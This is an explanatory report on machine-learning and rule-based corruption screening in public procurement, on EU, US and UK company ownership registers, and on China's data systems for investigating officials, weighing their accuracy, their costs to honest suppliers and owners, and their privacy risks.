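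A mayor would also find it hard to dispute a score, because only 55 of the 454 budget items that affected the predictions always moved the predicted risk in the same direction. Higher farm spending, for example, could raise one town's score and lower another's.

Even with random audits, academics and auditors can disagree about what counts as corruption. Muço (2025), in *Measuring Corruption from Text Data*, built an index of corruption from the wording and length of the Brazilian audit reports. The index explained 71–73% of the variation in academics' counts of corrupt acts where two teams of coders agreed or nearly agreed, but only 31% of the variation in the auditors' counts of severe irregularities. The academics had judged how criminal an act was, while the auditors mainly considered how much money the government might lose. A classifier trained on the academics' labels could therefore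 rank towns differently from one trained on the auditors' labels.

### Cartels in seven European countries

A procurement cartel is a group of firms that secretly agree which of them will win a contract and at what price. Fazekas and colleagues collected public data on 73 proven cartels in Bulgaria, France, Hungary, Latvia, Portugal, Spain and Sweden. They used contracts from the same markets after authorities broke up the cartel as examples of honest competition. These contracts are a more convincing comparison than contracts from a random set of unsanctioned firms, although some companies may have continued colluding.

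Their random forest combined information on prices, numbers of bidders, subcontracting and other behaviour. It distinguished cartel contracts from the others with 70–84% accuracy across all the countries. When the researchers trained and tested a model on a single cartel, accuracy rose to 97% according to the abstract and 94% according to the introduction.

The gap is large because cartels cheat in different ways. The chosen winner's rivals may stay away, leaving a single bidder, or they may submit deliberately expensive bids so that the tender looks competitive. A model trained only on the first kind of cartel would associate many bidders with honest tenders and miss the second kind. Adding cases from other countries usually improved the predictions for a given country, though unevenly.

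A model trained on only one cartel has to separate contracts from before and after the investigation, so it could also rely on anything else that changed at about the same time, such as a new purchasing law. Those changes would be useless for detecting cartels in another market. Even the 70–84% may be too high for a cartel nobody has discovered, because the test data were a random sample and may have included contracts from cartels the model had trained on.

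### Food prices in Ukraine

The Ukrainian system detects unusual prices but doesn't predict corruption. *Explainable Detection of Anomalous Unit Prices in Public Procurement* (Babarytskyi, Bilova and Babarytskyi, 2026) covers 16,103 food purchases, nearly all published during two weeks in September 2026. The software converts pack prices into prices per kilogram or litre and groups similar goods. Fixed statistical rules then flag unusual prices, and a trained classifier ranks them by how likely a reviewer is to think them worth examining.

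The researchers had no verdicts from professional auditors, so they asked Claude to label a sample of 400 purchases. It confirmed 54 as worth an auditor's attention, of which 31 were data errors. One record listed frozen fish at 231,800 hryvnias a kilogram, when about 190 was normal, because someone had entered the total for the whole order. Other cases looked more like overcharging, such as sugar at four times the usual price.

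Measured against Claude's labels, the classifier had an average precision of 0.81, compared with 0.51 for the best simple rule. Average precision summarises precision over a whole ranking, and a perfect ranking scores 1. One of the researchers, who is not an auditor, then labelled 80 of the purchases without seeing Claude's answers and disagreed with Claude on 14. With those corrections, the classifier's score fell to 0.48, and its advantage over the simple rule was small enough to be due to chance. Many of the disagreements were about whether two goods were comparable, such as vanilla sugar and ordinary sugar.

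The researchers also planted false prices in the data. The classifier found about three-quarters of the prices that were wrong by a factor of 1,000, but only a third of those that were two or three times too high or about half the correct price. It would probably catch a clerk's confusion of grams with kilograms, but would often miss a supplier doubling the price of butter.

### Why the scores fall

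All four models did worse, at least in part, when the researchers changed the cases or the people who judged them.

| | Training examples | Main result | Result on a harder test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mexico | Contracts of sanctioned firms | 2.3 times as many known cases as chance | 1.8 to 2.3 times in later years |
| Brazil | Random audits of municipalities | 72% accuracy | 62.5% on unseen municipalities |
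| Seven European countries | Proven cartels | 94% or 97% accuracy within one cartel | 70–84% across many cartels |
| Ukraine | Prices labelled by a language model | 0.81 average precision | 0.48 with a person's corrections |

The rows use different measures, so they don't show which model is best. The Mexican model's score fell the least, probably because even its main test used companies that weren't in its training data. In Brazil, the training data included other years from the towns in the main test. A town's budget changes slowly and an audit result covers a mayor's whole term, so the model could do well by recognising the town. The Ukrainian score fell because the reviewer applied different standards to the same prices.

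An audit office that buys software to predict corruption should ask for results on companies, towns and cartels that were not in the model's training data. It should also expect lower precision than in a study whose sample contains an unusually large share of offenders, because offenders are rarer in the records it will screen.

### Screening systems in official use

Several governments, including China's, already screen contracts by computer. Ukraine's State Audit Service uses automatic indicators set out in a finance ministry order. According to Babarytskyi and colleagues, indicators of this kind cover features of the procedure, such as a single bidder or a repeated winner, and largely ignore the price. Kazakhstan also has a tool that checks state purchases for red flags.

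Brazil's ALICE, whose name abbreviates the Portuguese for "analysis of tenders and notices", screens tenders before the government signs a contract. It searches newly published tender documents for signs of irregularities and emails the results to auditors. A tender might, for example, require experience that only one company has. An auditor reads the document and decides whether to question the agency, which can still correct or withdraw the tender. Early screening helps because cancelling a tender is much easier than recovering money from a contractor.

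Portugal's Court of Auditors must approve many large public contracts before they take full effect. It has worked with the OECD on risk indicators that help its staff choose which contracts to examine. The indicators affect only the order of the work, and the court still decides on each contract.

The savings from such tools are hard to measure. If ALICE flags a tender worth 10 million reais and the agency cancels it, the government may still need the goods and buy them a month later for 9.5 million, saving only half a million. The auditors might also have found the problem without the software. A fair estimate would compare flagged contracts with a random sample that auditors examined just as carefully, and follow both groups to a final price or a court judgment. No such comparison appears to exist for ALICE, the Portuguese system or the Kazakh tool, so there is no firm figure for the money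 they have saved or the corruption cases they have helped to prove. The gain from targeted audits in Brazil comes from a simulation, and Ash and colleagues warn that a real policy might achieve less.

### How officials and firms can avoid a flag

Red-flag indicators are easiest to avoid when they have fixed thresholds. In the Mexican version of the Corruption Risk Index, giving bidders six days instead of five cuts a tender's deadline score from 0.66 to 0, and waiting five days instead of four to choose the winner cuts another score from 0.75 to 0.25. An official could make both changes and still give the contract to a friend. The friend can avoid the single-bidder flag by asking another firm to submit a losing bid, as some European cartels do. Babarytskyi and colleagues cite an Italian study suggesting that the most closely watched indicators may be the least informative.

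Network features are harder to manipulate because a supplier can't easily leave the core of the network without giving up contracts. It could split its business among several new companies, though, and the software would then need good entity resolution and reliable ownership records to connect them.

Ash and colleagues point out that publishing a model would deter officials from misconduct they can't easily disguise, but would help them conceal the rest. Keeping the model secret avoids this problem for a while, but an honest mayor then can't find out why the auditors came. Their results also show how hard it is to measure success. The model predicted less corruption in municipalities after an audit had found some, but the researchers couldn't rule out that officials had switched to methods it didn't detect.

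### Honest suppliers in small markets

Many red flags are also normal features of a small market. Suppose that a remote hospital holds an open tender for oxygen, allows nine days for bids and chooses a winner ten days later. Only one company delivers to the area, and its contract takes half of the hospital's purchasing budget. A large city hospital follows exactly the same procedure and gets several bids. These are their scores on the six indicators in the Mexican index:

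| | Remote hospital | City hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Type of procedure | 0 | 0 |
| Time for bids | 0 | 0 |
| Time to decide | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Single bidder | 1 | 0 |
| Supplier's share of the buyer's spending | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| Benford's law | 0.5 | 0 |
| Average | 0.38 | 0.05 |

The hospitals are invented, but the scoring follows the published rules. The remote hospital gets half a point because it signs too few contracts for the Benford test. Its supplier's score is more than seven times as high because of factors that neither the supplier nor the hospital can control.

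A trained model may burden different firms. Since the Mexican model associated fraud with suppliers that had many contracts and were near the core, it would be more likely to flag the honest medicine wholesaler than the oxygen company. Auditors can reduce both errors by comparing a supplier with others in the same trade and region, but a remote area may have no others.

### Does a flag only direct an audit?

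People who defend these systems reply that auditors have to choose their cases somehow, and that a flag only helps them choose and is not an accusation. They consider it a modest burden for an honest supplier to find some invoices and answer questions if the alternative is to let corruption continue. The Ukrainian system is careful not to treat flags as accusations. Its screens don't use the word "violation", reviewers see the reasons for each score, and a second auditor has to approve a verdict before it becomes final.

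The reply is sound as long as the auditors judge each case for themselves, but a flag can influence them. In a first round of labelling, the Ukrainian researchers showed Claude their earlier system's decision and risk score for each purchase, and it confirmed 52% of the 50 purchases with the highest risk scores. When they hid this information in a second round, it confirmed 42%. This evidence is only suggestive, because the rounds differed in other ways too and a language model isn't an auditor. The British and American cases described earlier are stronger evidence, since tax officials there stopped benefits or seized money before hearing the explanation. Nothing in the software prevents an understaffed audit office from doing the same.

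Audits also produce the training data for the next model. Suppose that 10% of contracts are corrupt in both the north and the south of a country. Auditors inspect 160 contracts in the north and find 16 corrupt ones, then inspect 40 in the south and find 4. A model trained only on the proven cases will estimate that corruption is four times as common in the north. The auditors then send even more staff there, and the next set of cases appears to confirm the estimate. Mexico's direct awards may have been overlooked in a similar way.

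Ash and colleagues propose keeping some random audits alongside the targeted ones. In the example, 100 random inspections per region would find about ten corrupt contracts in each and expose the model's mistake. Random audits would also give officials with low scores a reason to stay honest and show how many corrupt contracts the software had missed.

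## Company ownership registers in Europe and the United States

Beneficial ownership registers can link a supplier's separate companies to one person. Each company reports who ultimately owns or controls it, and the state records this in a central database. A register can show that a company with a road contract belongs to a member of the committee that awarded the contract, but it can't show that anyone took a bribe, because it doesn't record payments.

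### What a register records

The EU has required its members to keep registers of companies' beneficial owners since a 2015 directive, and it tightened the rules in 2024. Under the new definition, described in Transparency International EU's *European Union’s regulatory legislative framework on beneficial ownership* (2026), a beneficial owner is anyone who holds at least 25% of a company, directly or through other companies, or who controls it by other means. The register includes the owner's name, place of birth and full date of birth, and companies have 28 days to report a change.

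Suppose Anton Varga owns 60% of a holding company, which owns 40% of Larkfield Trading. His indirect stake in Larkfield is 24%, just under the 25% threshold. But he controls the holding company, and its stake is above the threshold, so Larkfield must name him anyway. If he instead keeps 20% and gives 20% each to four cousins, nobody reaches the threshold. Larkfield would still have to name him if he tells the cousins how to vote, but officials would have to find out that he does. A company that can't identify any owner must explain why and name its senior managers.

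Companies supply this information themselves, so a criminal can lie. Banks provide some check, because they must compare the register with what they know about a customer and ask for a correction if the two differ.

### Why investigators want the whole file

In 2018 the Czech branch of Transparency International used Slovakia's public online register to show that the Czech prime minister was the sole beneficiary of a large agricultural company. Transparency International EU's *Public Access to Beneficial Ownership Registers in the European Union* (2026) contrasts this with the Panama Papers, which depended on a leak.

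That search started with a famous name, but investigators often don't know which official to suspect. If they have a copy of the whole register, they can use software to compare every owner with every official, contractor or sanctioned person. Even a single search is more useful if it can start from a person. Estonia's register allows this, and Teige (2026), in *Estonia Misses EU Deadline on Company Ownership*, points out that such a search can reveal one owner behind two apparently unrelated businesses. A register also has to be complete, because a gap is most likely to protect someone who ignored the law.

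Transparency International EU also cites a World Bank finding that 70% of grand corruption cases involved anonymously owned companies. This gives investigators a good reason to want ownership data, but it doesn't mean that most anonymous companies are corrupt, because the World Bank started with corruption cases rather than companies. Flagging every company with a hidden owner would have the same base-rate problem as flagging every bank customer.

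### The 2022 ruling

In 2018 the EU required its member states to open their company ownership registers to everyone. The Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court, annulled that requirement on 22 November 2022.

Two disputes in Luxembourg led to the ruling, as Zigo (2023) explains in *CJEU*. A man identified only as WM was the beneficial owner of a property company. His work took him to unstable countries with high crime, and the company argued that publishing his details would expose him and his family to kidnapping, blackmail and violence. Another company, Sovim, argued that publication in itself violated its owner's rights, without claiming any special danger. Luxembourg's register refused to restrict access in either case, and the local court asked the Court of Justice for guidance.

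The directive allowed for cases like WM's. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *WM v Luxembourg Business Registers* (2022), countries could withhold an owner's details in exceptional circumstances, such as a disproportionate risk of fraud, kidnapping or intimidation. They could also require people to register and pay a fee to see the details.

The judges found that publishing an owner's details interfered with two rights in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, respect for private life (Article 7) and protection of personal data (Article 8). It did not matter that the details concerned business or whether the owner suffered any inconvenience. The judges considered the interference serious because anyone could use the data to profile a person's wealth and investments. Once someone had copied the data, the owner could do little about how others used them.

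A serious interference can still be lawful if it is necessary for an important aim. In its *Judgment of the Court in Joined Cases C-37/20 and C-601/20* (2022), the Court of Justice of the European Union accepted that fighting money laundering was important enough and that public registers could help. Earlier rules had given access to anyone who could show a legitimate interest, but the European Commission dropped that test partly because the term was hard to define. The Court held that this difficulty did not justify opening the registers to the general public, and that any extra benefit of doing so did not outweigh the extra intrusion.

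Giovanni Pitruzzella, the court's advocate general, had taken a milder view, advising the judges that the interference was moderate because a name, a nationality and the size of a stake reveal little about someone's intimate life. He wanted countries to know who was using their registers and, where necessary, to tell the owners.

The judges wrote that the press and civil society groups working against money laundering "have a legitimate interest in accessing information on beneficial ownership". Transparency International's *Legitimate interest 2.0* quotes this passage to argue for automatic access. The judges did not decide whether WM was in danger, because they had already annulled the rule for everyone.

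The ruling is persuasive if the earlier system works, because reporters then lose little and owners gain some protection. But eight countries immediately suspended public access, including for journalists. Transparency International's *EU court ruling on beneficial ownership registers* reports that a year later, reporters and campaigners in 13 of the 27 member states had no access or had to meet often complex requirements to get it.

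### How a reporter gets access

The EU's 2024 directive is meant to make the legitimate interest test workable by presuming that journalists, academics and civil society groups meet it if their work is connected with fighting money laundering or the crimes behind it.

Suppose a reporter in Vienna wants to know who owns Larkfield, a company registered in Cyprus. Under the directive, she can apply to the Austrian register with proof of her occupation. Since 10 November 2026, registers have had to answer within 12 working days, which can be extended by another 12. If Austria accepts her application, she gets a certificate valid for three years. Cyprus must accept the certificate as proof of her occupation and can't ask her to show a personal connection with Larkfield.

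She can then see the owner's name, month and year of birth, nationality, country of residence and stake in the company. She can also see past owners and a description of how the company is controlled. Nobody alerts Larkfield to the search, and if Varga later asks who has looked at his data, the register may disclose the search but must not identify her.

Conditions were much worse when Transparency International tried the registers of 14 countries in 2025. Transparency International's *Countdown to new EU beneficial ownership rules* describes portals that rejected foreign identity cards, forms available only in Lithuanian and a Spanish login that didn't work. These are some of the results:

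| Country | Response | Price per extract |
|---|---|---|
| Sweden | Immediate access | Free |
| Belgium | Answer in under a week | Free |
| France | Access after about 20 days | Free |
| Austria | Access after about 20 days | €4 |
| Ireland | Refused | Free |
| Hungary | Refused after four months | about €3.80 |
| Germany | No answer after about six months | €1.65 plus VAT |

Ireland asked for evidence that a company had links to a convicted person or held assets in a high-risk country, but reporters often need the register to find such evidence.

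### Which countries have complied

The deadline for the main access rules was 10 July 2026. On 25 September, the European Commission sent formal notices to 18 of the 27 member states for missing deadlines or failing to report their new laws. The 18, all listed in Abbott Pugh's *Two months on* (2026), include Germany, France, Spain, Poland, Austria and Cyprus. Seven of them had also received notices over an earlier deadline. MLex's *Eleven EU states pressed to fully implement money-laundering rules* (2025) lists all 11 countries that received those earlier notices.

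The Austrian reporter would therefore have trouble at both ends. When the two-month reply period ended on 25 November, some of the 18 had passed a law but had no working access route. Others had bills in parliament or only drafts, and for some Abbott Pugh found no new steps.

The nine countries that received no notice in September were Denmark, Hungary, Ireland, Italy, Latvia, Malta, Slovakia, Slovenia and Sweden. The lack of a notice doesn't prove that their registers work well for reporters, since Ireland and Hungary had both refused Transparency International's test applications a year earlier. Only a new round of applications could show whether those two have improved.

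Some countries broke the rules by keeping their registers too open. Estonia's register was still public in November 2026. Poland's was public in August, when staff at Kyckr, a company that sells register data, looked up an owner and could see the person's national identity number. Bulgaria plans to end free access by 17 December 2027, according to *България затваря достъпа до действителните собственици на фирмите заради ЕС* (Соколова and Николов, 2026). Czechia, by contrast, closed its public register in December 2025 until its new procedures were ready.

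Latvia has decided to keep data on companies' beneficial owners public, according to a June report in Деловые ведомости, *Латвия оставит данные о бенефициарах публичными, Эстония ограничит доступ* (2026). A September ruling by the Court of Justice of the European Union may make that harder. Seventeen minority shareholders had challenged a Latvian law that put shareholders' names, identity numbers and contact addresses online, where anonymous users could download them in bulk. In *Judgment of the Court in Case C-798/24* (2026), the court ruled that EU law forbids publishing such data online without any conditions on access, even for a purpose in the general interest. Although the case concerned shareholders rather than beneficial owners, the judges objected to the same kind of access that Latvia wants to preserve.

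### The United States stops collecting

The American register was never public. Congress created it in 2021 through the Corporate Transparency Act, which required companies to report their owners to FinCEN, part of the Treasury. Police and prosecutors were the main intended users.

In March 2025 FinCEN issued an interim rule exempting American companies and citizens from beneficial ownership reporting. It made the exemption permanent in August 2026 and said it would delete the information Americans had already reported (U.S. Treasury, *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements*, 2026). Foreign companies registered to do business in the United States must still name their foreign owners. A Cypriot company might therefore have to report Varga, but he could avoid this by forming a new company in Delaware.

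Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent justified the change as relief for millions of law-abiding business owners. That is a fair reason to stop requiring forms from a family bakery whose owner everyone knows, but a weaker reason to delete completed forms, since keeping them requires no work from the bakery. Still, old records become inaccurate, and any database of home addresses and identity documents can leak.

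Twenty states and the District of Columbia sued on 27 October 2026. According to the Oregon Department of Justice's *AG Rayfield Challenges Trump Administration’s Gift to Fraudsters and Tax Cheats* (2026), they say that FinCEN has exempted 99.9% of the businesses covered by the law and that an agency can't cancel what Congress enacted. They have also asked the court to stop FinCEN from deleting records. The exemption remains in force, and it is unclear whether FinCEN has begun deleting records, according to *State Attorneys General Sue to Challenge FinCEN’s Beneficial Ownership Reporting Rule*, a summary by the law firm Sidley.

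The Corporate Transparency Act itself has survived so far. In October, the Supreme Court declined to hear two challenges from small-business groups, according to MLex's *Corporate Transparency Act cases declined by US Supreme Court*. If the states win, American companies may have to report their owners again.

### Britain's public register

The 2022 ruling doesn't bind the United Kingdom because it has left the EU. According to Transparency International, the UK was among the first countries to promise a public register after the Panama Papers. Anyone can search the register for free at Companies House, the government's company registry, or download the whole file. The register lists each owner's name, month and year of birth, nationality, country of residence and type of control.

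For years Companies House accepted almost anything people submitted. In November 2025 it began requiring new directors and owners to prove their identity, usually with a passport or driving licence and a photograph of their face, and it gave existing ones a transition period. The check makes it harder to register an invented person, but it doesn't verify ownership, so a launderer can still pay someone with a genuine passport to pose as the owner.

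### Two records for Anton Varga

Suppose a list of officials includes an Anton Varga, born in March 1971, who sits on a road-building committee. The ownership register lists an Anton Varga, also born in March 1971, as the owner of a construction company with a contract from that committee. Entity resolution is the task of determining whether these are the same man.

Adults' birth dates are spread over roughly 60 years, or 720 months. If k other adults in the country have the same name, about one in 720 of them was born in the official's birth month. Before looking at the birth dates, assume that the official is as likely as any of his namesakes to own the company. Once the dates match, the chance that he is the owner is

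p = 1 / (1 + k/720).

| Other adults with the name | Chance that the official is the owner |
|---|---|
| 5 | 99% |
| 500 | 59% |
| 5,000 | 13% |

The two records agree equally well in every row. Only the number of namesakes changes, and as it rises, the match goes from nearly certain to probably wrong. Good matching software therefore gives common names less weight. The calculation also somewhat overstates the probability that the match is correct, because names go in and out of fashion. If nearly all 500 namesakes were born in the same 20 years as the official, that probability falls from 59% to 32%.

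Checking a whole list adds another problem. Suppose that a program compares 10,000 officials with a full register. Of these officials, 300 really own companies, and each official shares a name with an average of 20 other owners. (All these figures are invented.)

| Details compared | Correct matches | False matches | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name only | 300 | 200,000 | 0.15% |
| Name, month and year of birth | 300 | about 278 | 52% |
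| Name and full date of birth | 300 | about 9 | 97% |

The EU gives reporters the details in the middle row but shows the day of birth only to the authorities. Hiding the day protects owners from identity theft, but in this example it makes false matches 30 times as common. Checking nationality and country of residence would remove few of these matches, since most of the officials and their namesakes are citizens of the same country.

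A false match can easily become an accusation. The software links the committee to the builder, and a reporter writes that an official awarded a contract to his own company. The official denies it, but that doesn't settle the question, because a guilty official would deny it too. The other Varga, who has run an honest building firm for 20 years, may lose public work, and a bank that screens the news may close his account. To prevent this, the reporter could compare signatures or addresses in company filings and ask both men for their full dates of birth before publication. A newsroom could also run these checks on a random sample of its matches to measure the error rate in its own data.

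Strict matching produces the opposite error. A program that requires identical spelling will miss an official whose name appears as Varga in one register and Варга in another, or one who registered a company before changing her name.

### Who is in danger from an open register

Secrecy helps corrupt officials hide what they own, but it also protects people with honest reasons for privacy. A thief could use a public register to look for rich owners nearby, so street addresses are riskier to publish than the size of a stake. A former partner could use it to find someone who has fled. A hostile government could download the register, match it with a list of exiles and put pressure on those who own businesses or still have family at home. It would need no court order and, if users didn't have to identify themselves, would leave no trace.

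There is little evidence on how often criminals use ownership registers to choose victims. WM described a risk, and the Latvian shareholders argued that dishonest people were likely to misuse their data, but neither case depended on proof that a criminal had chosen a victim this way. Supporters of open registers can point to actual discoveries, such as the Czech prime minister's company. But blackmailers have no reason to reveal where they got their information, so a lack of known victims is weak evidence that open registers are safe.

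Exemptions protect people in danger only if they know about the threat and can document it, as WM tried to do. An exemption doesn't help someone who learns of the danger only after a stranger has copied the file.

### Does legitimate interest suit machine analysis?

The new rules could work well for a reporter who already suspects a company, provided that registers answer on time. Software that looks for unknown suspects needs general access to a register, because a user who must request each company separately has to suspect it before seeing the evidence. When Transparency International tested the system, only France and Spain gave general access to approved users. Finland and Lithuania offered it under a contract, for which Finland charged €200.

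Price alone can rule out a large comparison. The Mexican procurement study covered nearly 260,000 suppliers. Germany charges €1.65 an extract, so looking up the owners of that many companies there would cost about €430,000 before tax.

The 2024 directive removes the case-by-case test for journalists and requires registers to hold their data in machine-readable form, but it describes a right to consult the register, not to copy it. Estonia's planned restrictions cover automated queries as well as individual searches, according to the e-Business Register's *Change in access to beneficial ownership data from 10 July 2026*. An approved reporter could in principle still run automated queries, but much depends on how many the register allows and whether she can keep the results.

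There are good reasons not to give her the whole file. Most owners in it are under no suspicion, so comparing them all with lists of officials is close to bulk financial surveillance, even if a newspaper does it. A leak from the newsroom would also undo the protection the judges wanted.

General access under contract seems the best compromise. An approved newsroom could download the file for a stated purpose if it agreed to keep it secure and publish only what it had confirmed. The register could replace each owner's day of birth with a random number that was the same for all that person's companies. Software could then link the companies with certainty, but would still need a birth date to match an owner to an outside list of officials.

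Public authorities don't face these obstacles. The directive gives police, tax offices and financial investigators immediate, free and unfiltered access to the connected registers of all member states, without alerting the companies. These authorities can search the registers for a corrupt minister's name far more easily than a reporter can, but they may work for that minister's government.

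## China's use of AI to investigate officials

China's main anti-corruption body is the Central Commission for Discipline Inspection, which belongs to the Communist Party. It forms a single organisation with the National Supervisory Commission, a state body, and has local branches across the country. Together they can investigate party members and anyone who holds public office. They also run much of the software that monitors officials' records, so the software used to detect bribery is also a surveillance system. Nearly all published results come from the commissions or state media, and outsiders cannot check them.

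### The Wuhan repair company

Chinese flat owners pay into funds for major repairs to their buildings. In November 2026, the central commission publicised the case of a construction company in Wuhan that had taken on 116 repairs paid for by such funds. Mark (2026), in *China tackles govt corruption with AI*, reposted a South China Morning Post headline that credited AI with the discovery. *靶向整治维修资金管理突出问题* (方圆 and 王宏成, 2026), the account in the commission's own newspaper, never mentions AI and describes a "big data" model built on five fixed rules.

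Investigators and other city departments first combined housing estates' repair ledgers, details of key construction workers, personnel records of housing officials, and logs of what officials did in the approval software. The rules then searched these records for:

- companies under the same controller
- rigged bidding within an area
- repeated claims for the same repair
- an unusually high share of emergency repairs
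- abnormal activity in the approval logs

According to the alert, the company had won more than ten projects that year, mostly on estates where it had worked before. It had cut its registered capital from 50 million yuan to 10 million and had paid in none of it. The unpaid capital proved little by itself, because Chinese companies have years to pay it in. But the company also had only a few employees and no building crew, and some projects showed no sign of construction work. Over five years, its contracts had involved 66.1 million yuan (about $9 million) on 84 estates. The paperwork for each project looked complete, so an official checking one file at a time would probably have noticed nothing.

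Investigators then confirmed that companies had rigged bids. Irregularities in the approval logs led them to the head of a district housing bureau's property section, who had told staff to break the rules and had improper financial dealings with builders. They placed this official in *liuzhi*, the commissions' own form of detention. Within a month they had opened cases against nine officials. The software compared records from separate offices, while people wrote its rules, questioned the suspects and established where the money went.

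Between August and the end of October, the Wuhan model produced 260 alerts. These yielded 65 leads for investigators, cases against 107 people and punishments for 57. The commission's newspaper doesn't report what happened to the other 195 alerts or how much money the homeowners got back.

### Zero Trust

The Chinese Academy of Sciences worked with the party's discipline bodies to develop Zero Trust, an earlier system that looked much further into officials' private lives. By 2019 it had run in 30 counties and cities, about 1% of the country. Its developers chose poor and remote places to avoid resistance from powerful officials, according to Chen's South China Morning Post report, *Is China’s corruption-busting AI system ‘Zero Trust’ being turned off*.

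Zero Trust could search more than 150 protected databases held by central and local government. It mapped an official's relatives and friends, then looked for events such as a jump in savings, a new car or a bid for a government contract in any of their names. It calculated the chance that the event was corrupt and alerted the authorities if the result passed a threshold. It could also use satellite images to check whether a village had built the road it received money for. Unlike the Wuhan model, it learned from examples, which inspectors had spent many hours labelling by hand.

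The system had reportedly caught 8,721 officials since 2012 for embezzlement, abuse of power, misuse of funds and nepotism. Some went to prison, but most kept their jobs after a warning or minor punishment. Nobody outside the programme has confirmed the figure, and there is no count of officials the system wrongly flagged. One of its researchers told Chen that it was right in most cases but "not very good at explaining the process". An unexplained flag is hard to investigate because the inspector doesn't know which payment to examine. The Wuhan rules avoid this problem because every alert comes with a reason.

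Several local governments in Hunan province, including Mayang county and the city of Huaihua, stopped using Zero Trust. The newspaper asked in its headline whether the system had been too efficient, but there is little evidence for that. One researcher suggested that the governments "may not feel quite comfortable with the new technology", and none of them answered the newspaper's questions. In Xiushui county, where the system was still running, some officials objected that no law authorised a computer to access sensitive databases. This objection was reasonable, although it would also suit corrupt officials.

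### Provincial systems since 2021

No single national system appears to have replaced Zero Trust. Provinces and cities have built their own, and most depend on rules written by people, according to the Chinese commentary *用AI查贪官* (马江博说趋势, 2026). The largest it describes, in the rich coastal province of Zhejiang, started in 2021 and now connects 153 government systems, holds 6.4 billion records of official decisions and runs more than 2,900 models. Staff wrote about 300 rules based on the methods they found in over 1,000 past corruption cases.

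Many of the cases found this way are small. In Ningbo, a city in Zhejiang, a village official received a government subsidy for his post while also claiming more than 50,000 yuan in unemployment benefit. Each payment looked proper to the office that made it. The system found the overlap by comparing the two, and he had to repay the money.

Official figures for three of these systems show how many alerts became leads. The Jingmen figures come from an essay by the scholar Lü Jingsheng, which Cowhig (2026) translated in *AI Enlisted in PRC Efforts at Anti-Corruption, Oversight Expansion*.

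| | Alerts | Leads | Leads per 100 alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhejiang, to August 2025 | 198,000 | 59,000 | 30 |
| Wuhan, August to October 2026 | 260 | 65 | 25 |
| Jingmen, Hubei province | more than 3,900 | 85 | 2 |

Jingmen's staff had about 46 suspicious entries for every lead. The three systems may define an alert differently, so the table doesn't show which is most accurate.

Zhejiang reports that 73% of its alerts, or about 145,000, proved correct, but these produced only 59,000 leads. Unless several alerts often contributed to the same lead, most of the alerts counted as correct must have concerned something less serious than suspected misconduct, such as an error that an office could fix, so the 73% does not measure how accurately the system detects corruption.

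The newer systems also cover people around the official. Wuhan has added a map of companies connected with the staff who process repair applications. 千龙网's *以数智技术助力加强权力监督* (2026), an article by a scholar of discipline inspection at Renmin University in Beijing, recommends combining officials' integrity files with financial transactions, company credit records and court judgments. It also warns of biased algorithms, invented output and deliberately corrupted data.

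### Old tenders and language models

The best-known case that officials do attribute to AI began with a lighting project in Jiangshan, also in Zhejiang, for which twenty-six companies had bid. Years later, according to 吕's *AI介入招投标预警腐败蛛丝马迹，核查定案还需人类顺藤摸瓜* (2026), software found that the winner had received scores well above average despite unremarkable qualifications. Investigators discovered that the company's owner had paid 500,000 yuan for a favour from the official in charge of the tender, with a local official named Feng Jiang as go-between. They detained Feng in January 2025, according to The Standard's *China enlists AI to sniff out corruption in public bidding*, and a court later sentenced him to two and a half years in prison. A fixed rule comparing scores with qualifications could have produced the same alert, and the published accounts don't explain what kind of software was used.

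In Hefei, a language model compares bids for shared wording, images and typing errors. It found 44 identical typos in two supposedly independent bids for a sewer project. Local officials credit it with helping to solve 324 collusion cases, according to Xinhua's *AI sparks regulatory revolution in bidding in east China province* (2026).

In Suihua, in north-east China, investigators used the DeepSeek language model to check old-age subsidies and found three dead people who were still receiving money. Stefanie Kam of RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, calls this the beginning of a new era in her 2025 paper *AI-Powered Anti-Corruption Drive*, but a simple comparison with death records would also have found the three cases. 马江博说趋势 says that the commissions usually use language models to answer questions about procedure and help with documents, and that the central commission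 wants to develop its own models "steadily and prudently".

At least four provincial-level governments are using software to re-examine old construction projects, according to 凤凰网's *AI抓贪官，找陈年旧账里的破绽* (2026). Shanghai alone has reviewed 12,000 projects. This makes corruption riskier, since a bribe that nobody noticed at the time may come to light years later. It also affects honest business. Wang Conghu, a procurement specialist at Renmin University, told 凤凰网 that some officials who run tenders now hesitate even to hold normal meetings with companies.

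### Money for villagers and residents

The strongest argument for these systems is that they often help people who could not have investigated the theft themselves. In Laixi, in Shandong province, a village finance officer had mixed compensation for villagers' land with his own business money. Investigators compared the payment records, traced the missing sums and finished the case in 40 days. In Yuechi county, in Sichuan, software flagged a nursing home that was spending 20% more on each of its poorest residents than the county average. The deputy director had been inventing care subsidies. Residents would have had little chance of discovering this, and might have been afraid to complain.

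Zhejiang says its system has recovered 1.409 billion yuan (about $200 million), or some 24,000 yuan per lead. Though modest for a government, that is a large sum for a family that has lost its land. Xiong argues in *The Sword That Cuts Inward* that the system monitors people with power and leaves ordinary citizens alone. That fairly describes its targets, but the system also needs ordinary citizens' records. Zero Trust examined officials' friends and families, and Suihua's investigators searched pensioners' subsidy data.

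It is also unclear how much of the money inspectors would have recovered without the software. In Changsha, they have helped recover 3.12 million yuan in misused repair funds since 2025, and *把关键小事办到群众心坎上* (杨佳俊, 2026) mentions complaints, site visits and outside audits but no data model. In Chongqing, a campaign against abuses in property management recovered 7.49 million yuan for residents, and data screening was one source of leads. Software is most useful where victims don't know they have been cheated, but the main case in *重庆靶向纠治物业服务领域突出问题* (凤凰网重庆, 2026) began when residents complained to visiting inspectors about extra charges. The official responsible for supervising the property company had taken more than 1.27 million yuan from seven such firms.

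### Scoring the party's own committees

In Chongqing, the commission uses similar technology to monitor the "political ecology" of 255 party committees in districts, government departments, state companies and universities. The system collects some 57,000 records from 27 agencies and gives each committee an index and a profile of its problems. The criteria include political leadership and ideological guidance as well as how officials use their power. By August 2026 the system had sent out 323 warnings, according to 薛鹏 (2026), in *科技赋能政治监督*. One concerned a state company with weak party organisation and a risk of losing public assets.

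The warning was based partly on a risk of lost assets, which is a normal subject for an auditor, but also on weak party organisation, which isn't corruption. An official can therefore get into trouble with this system without taking any money.

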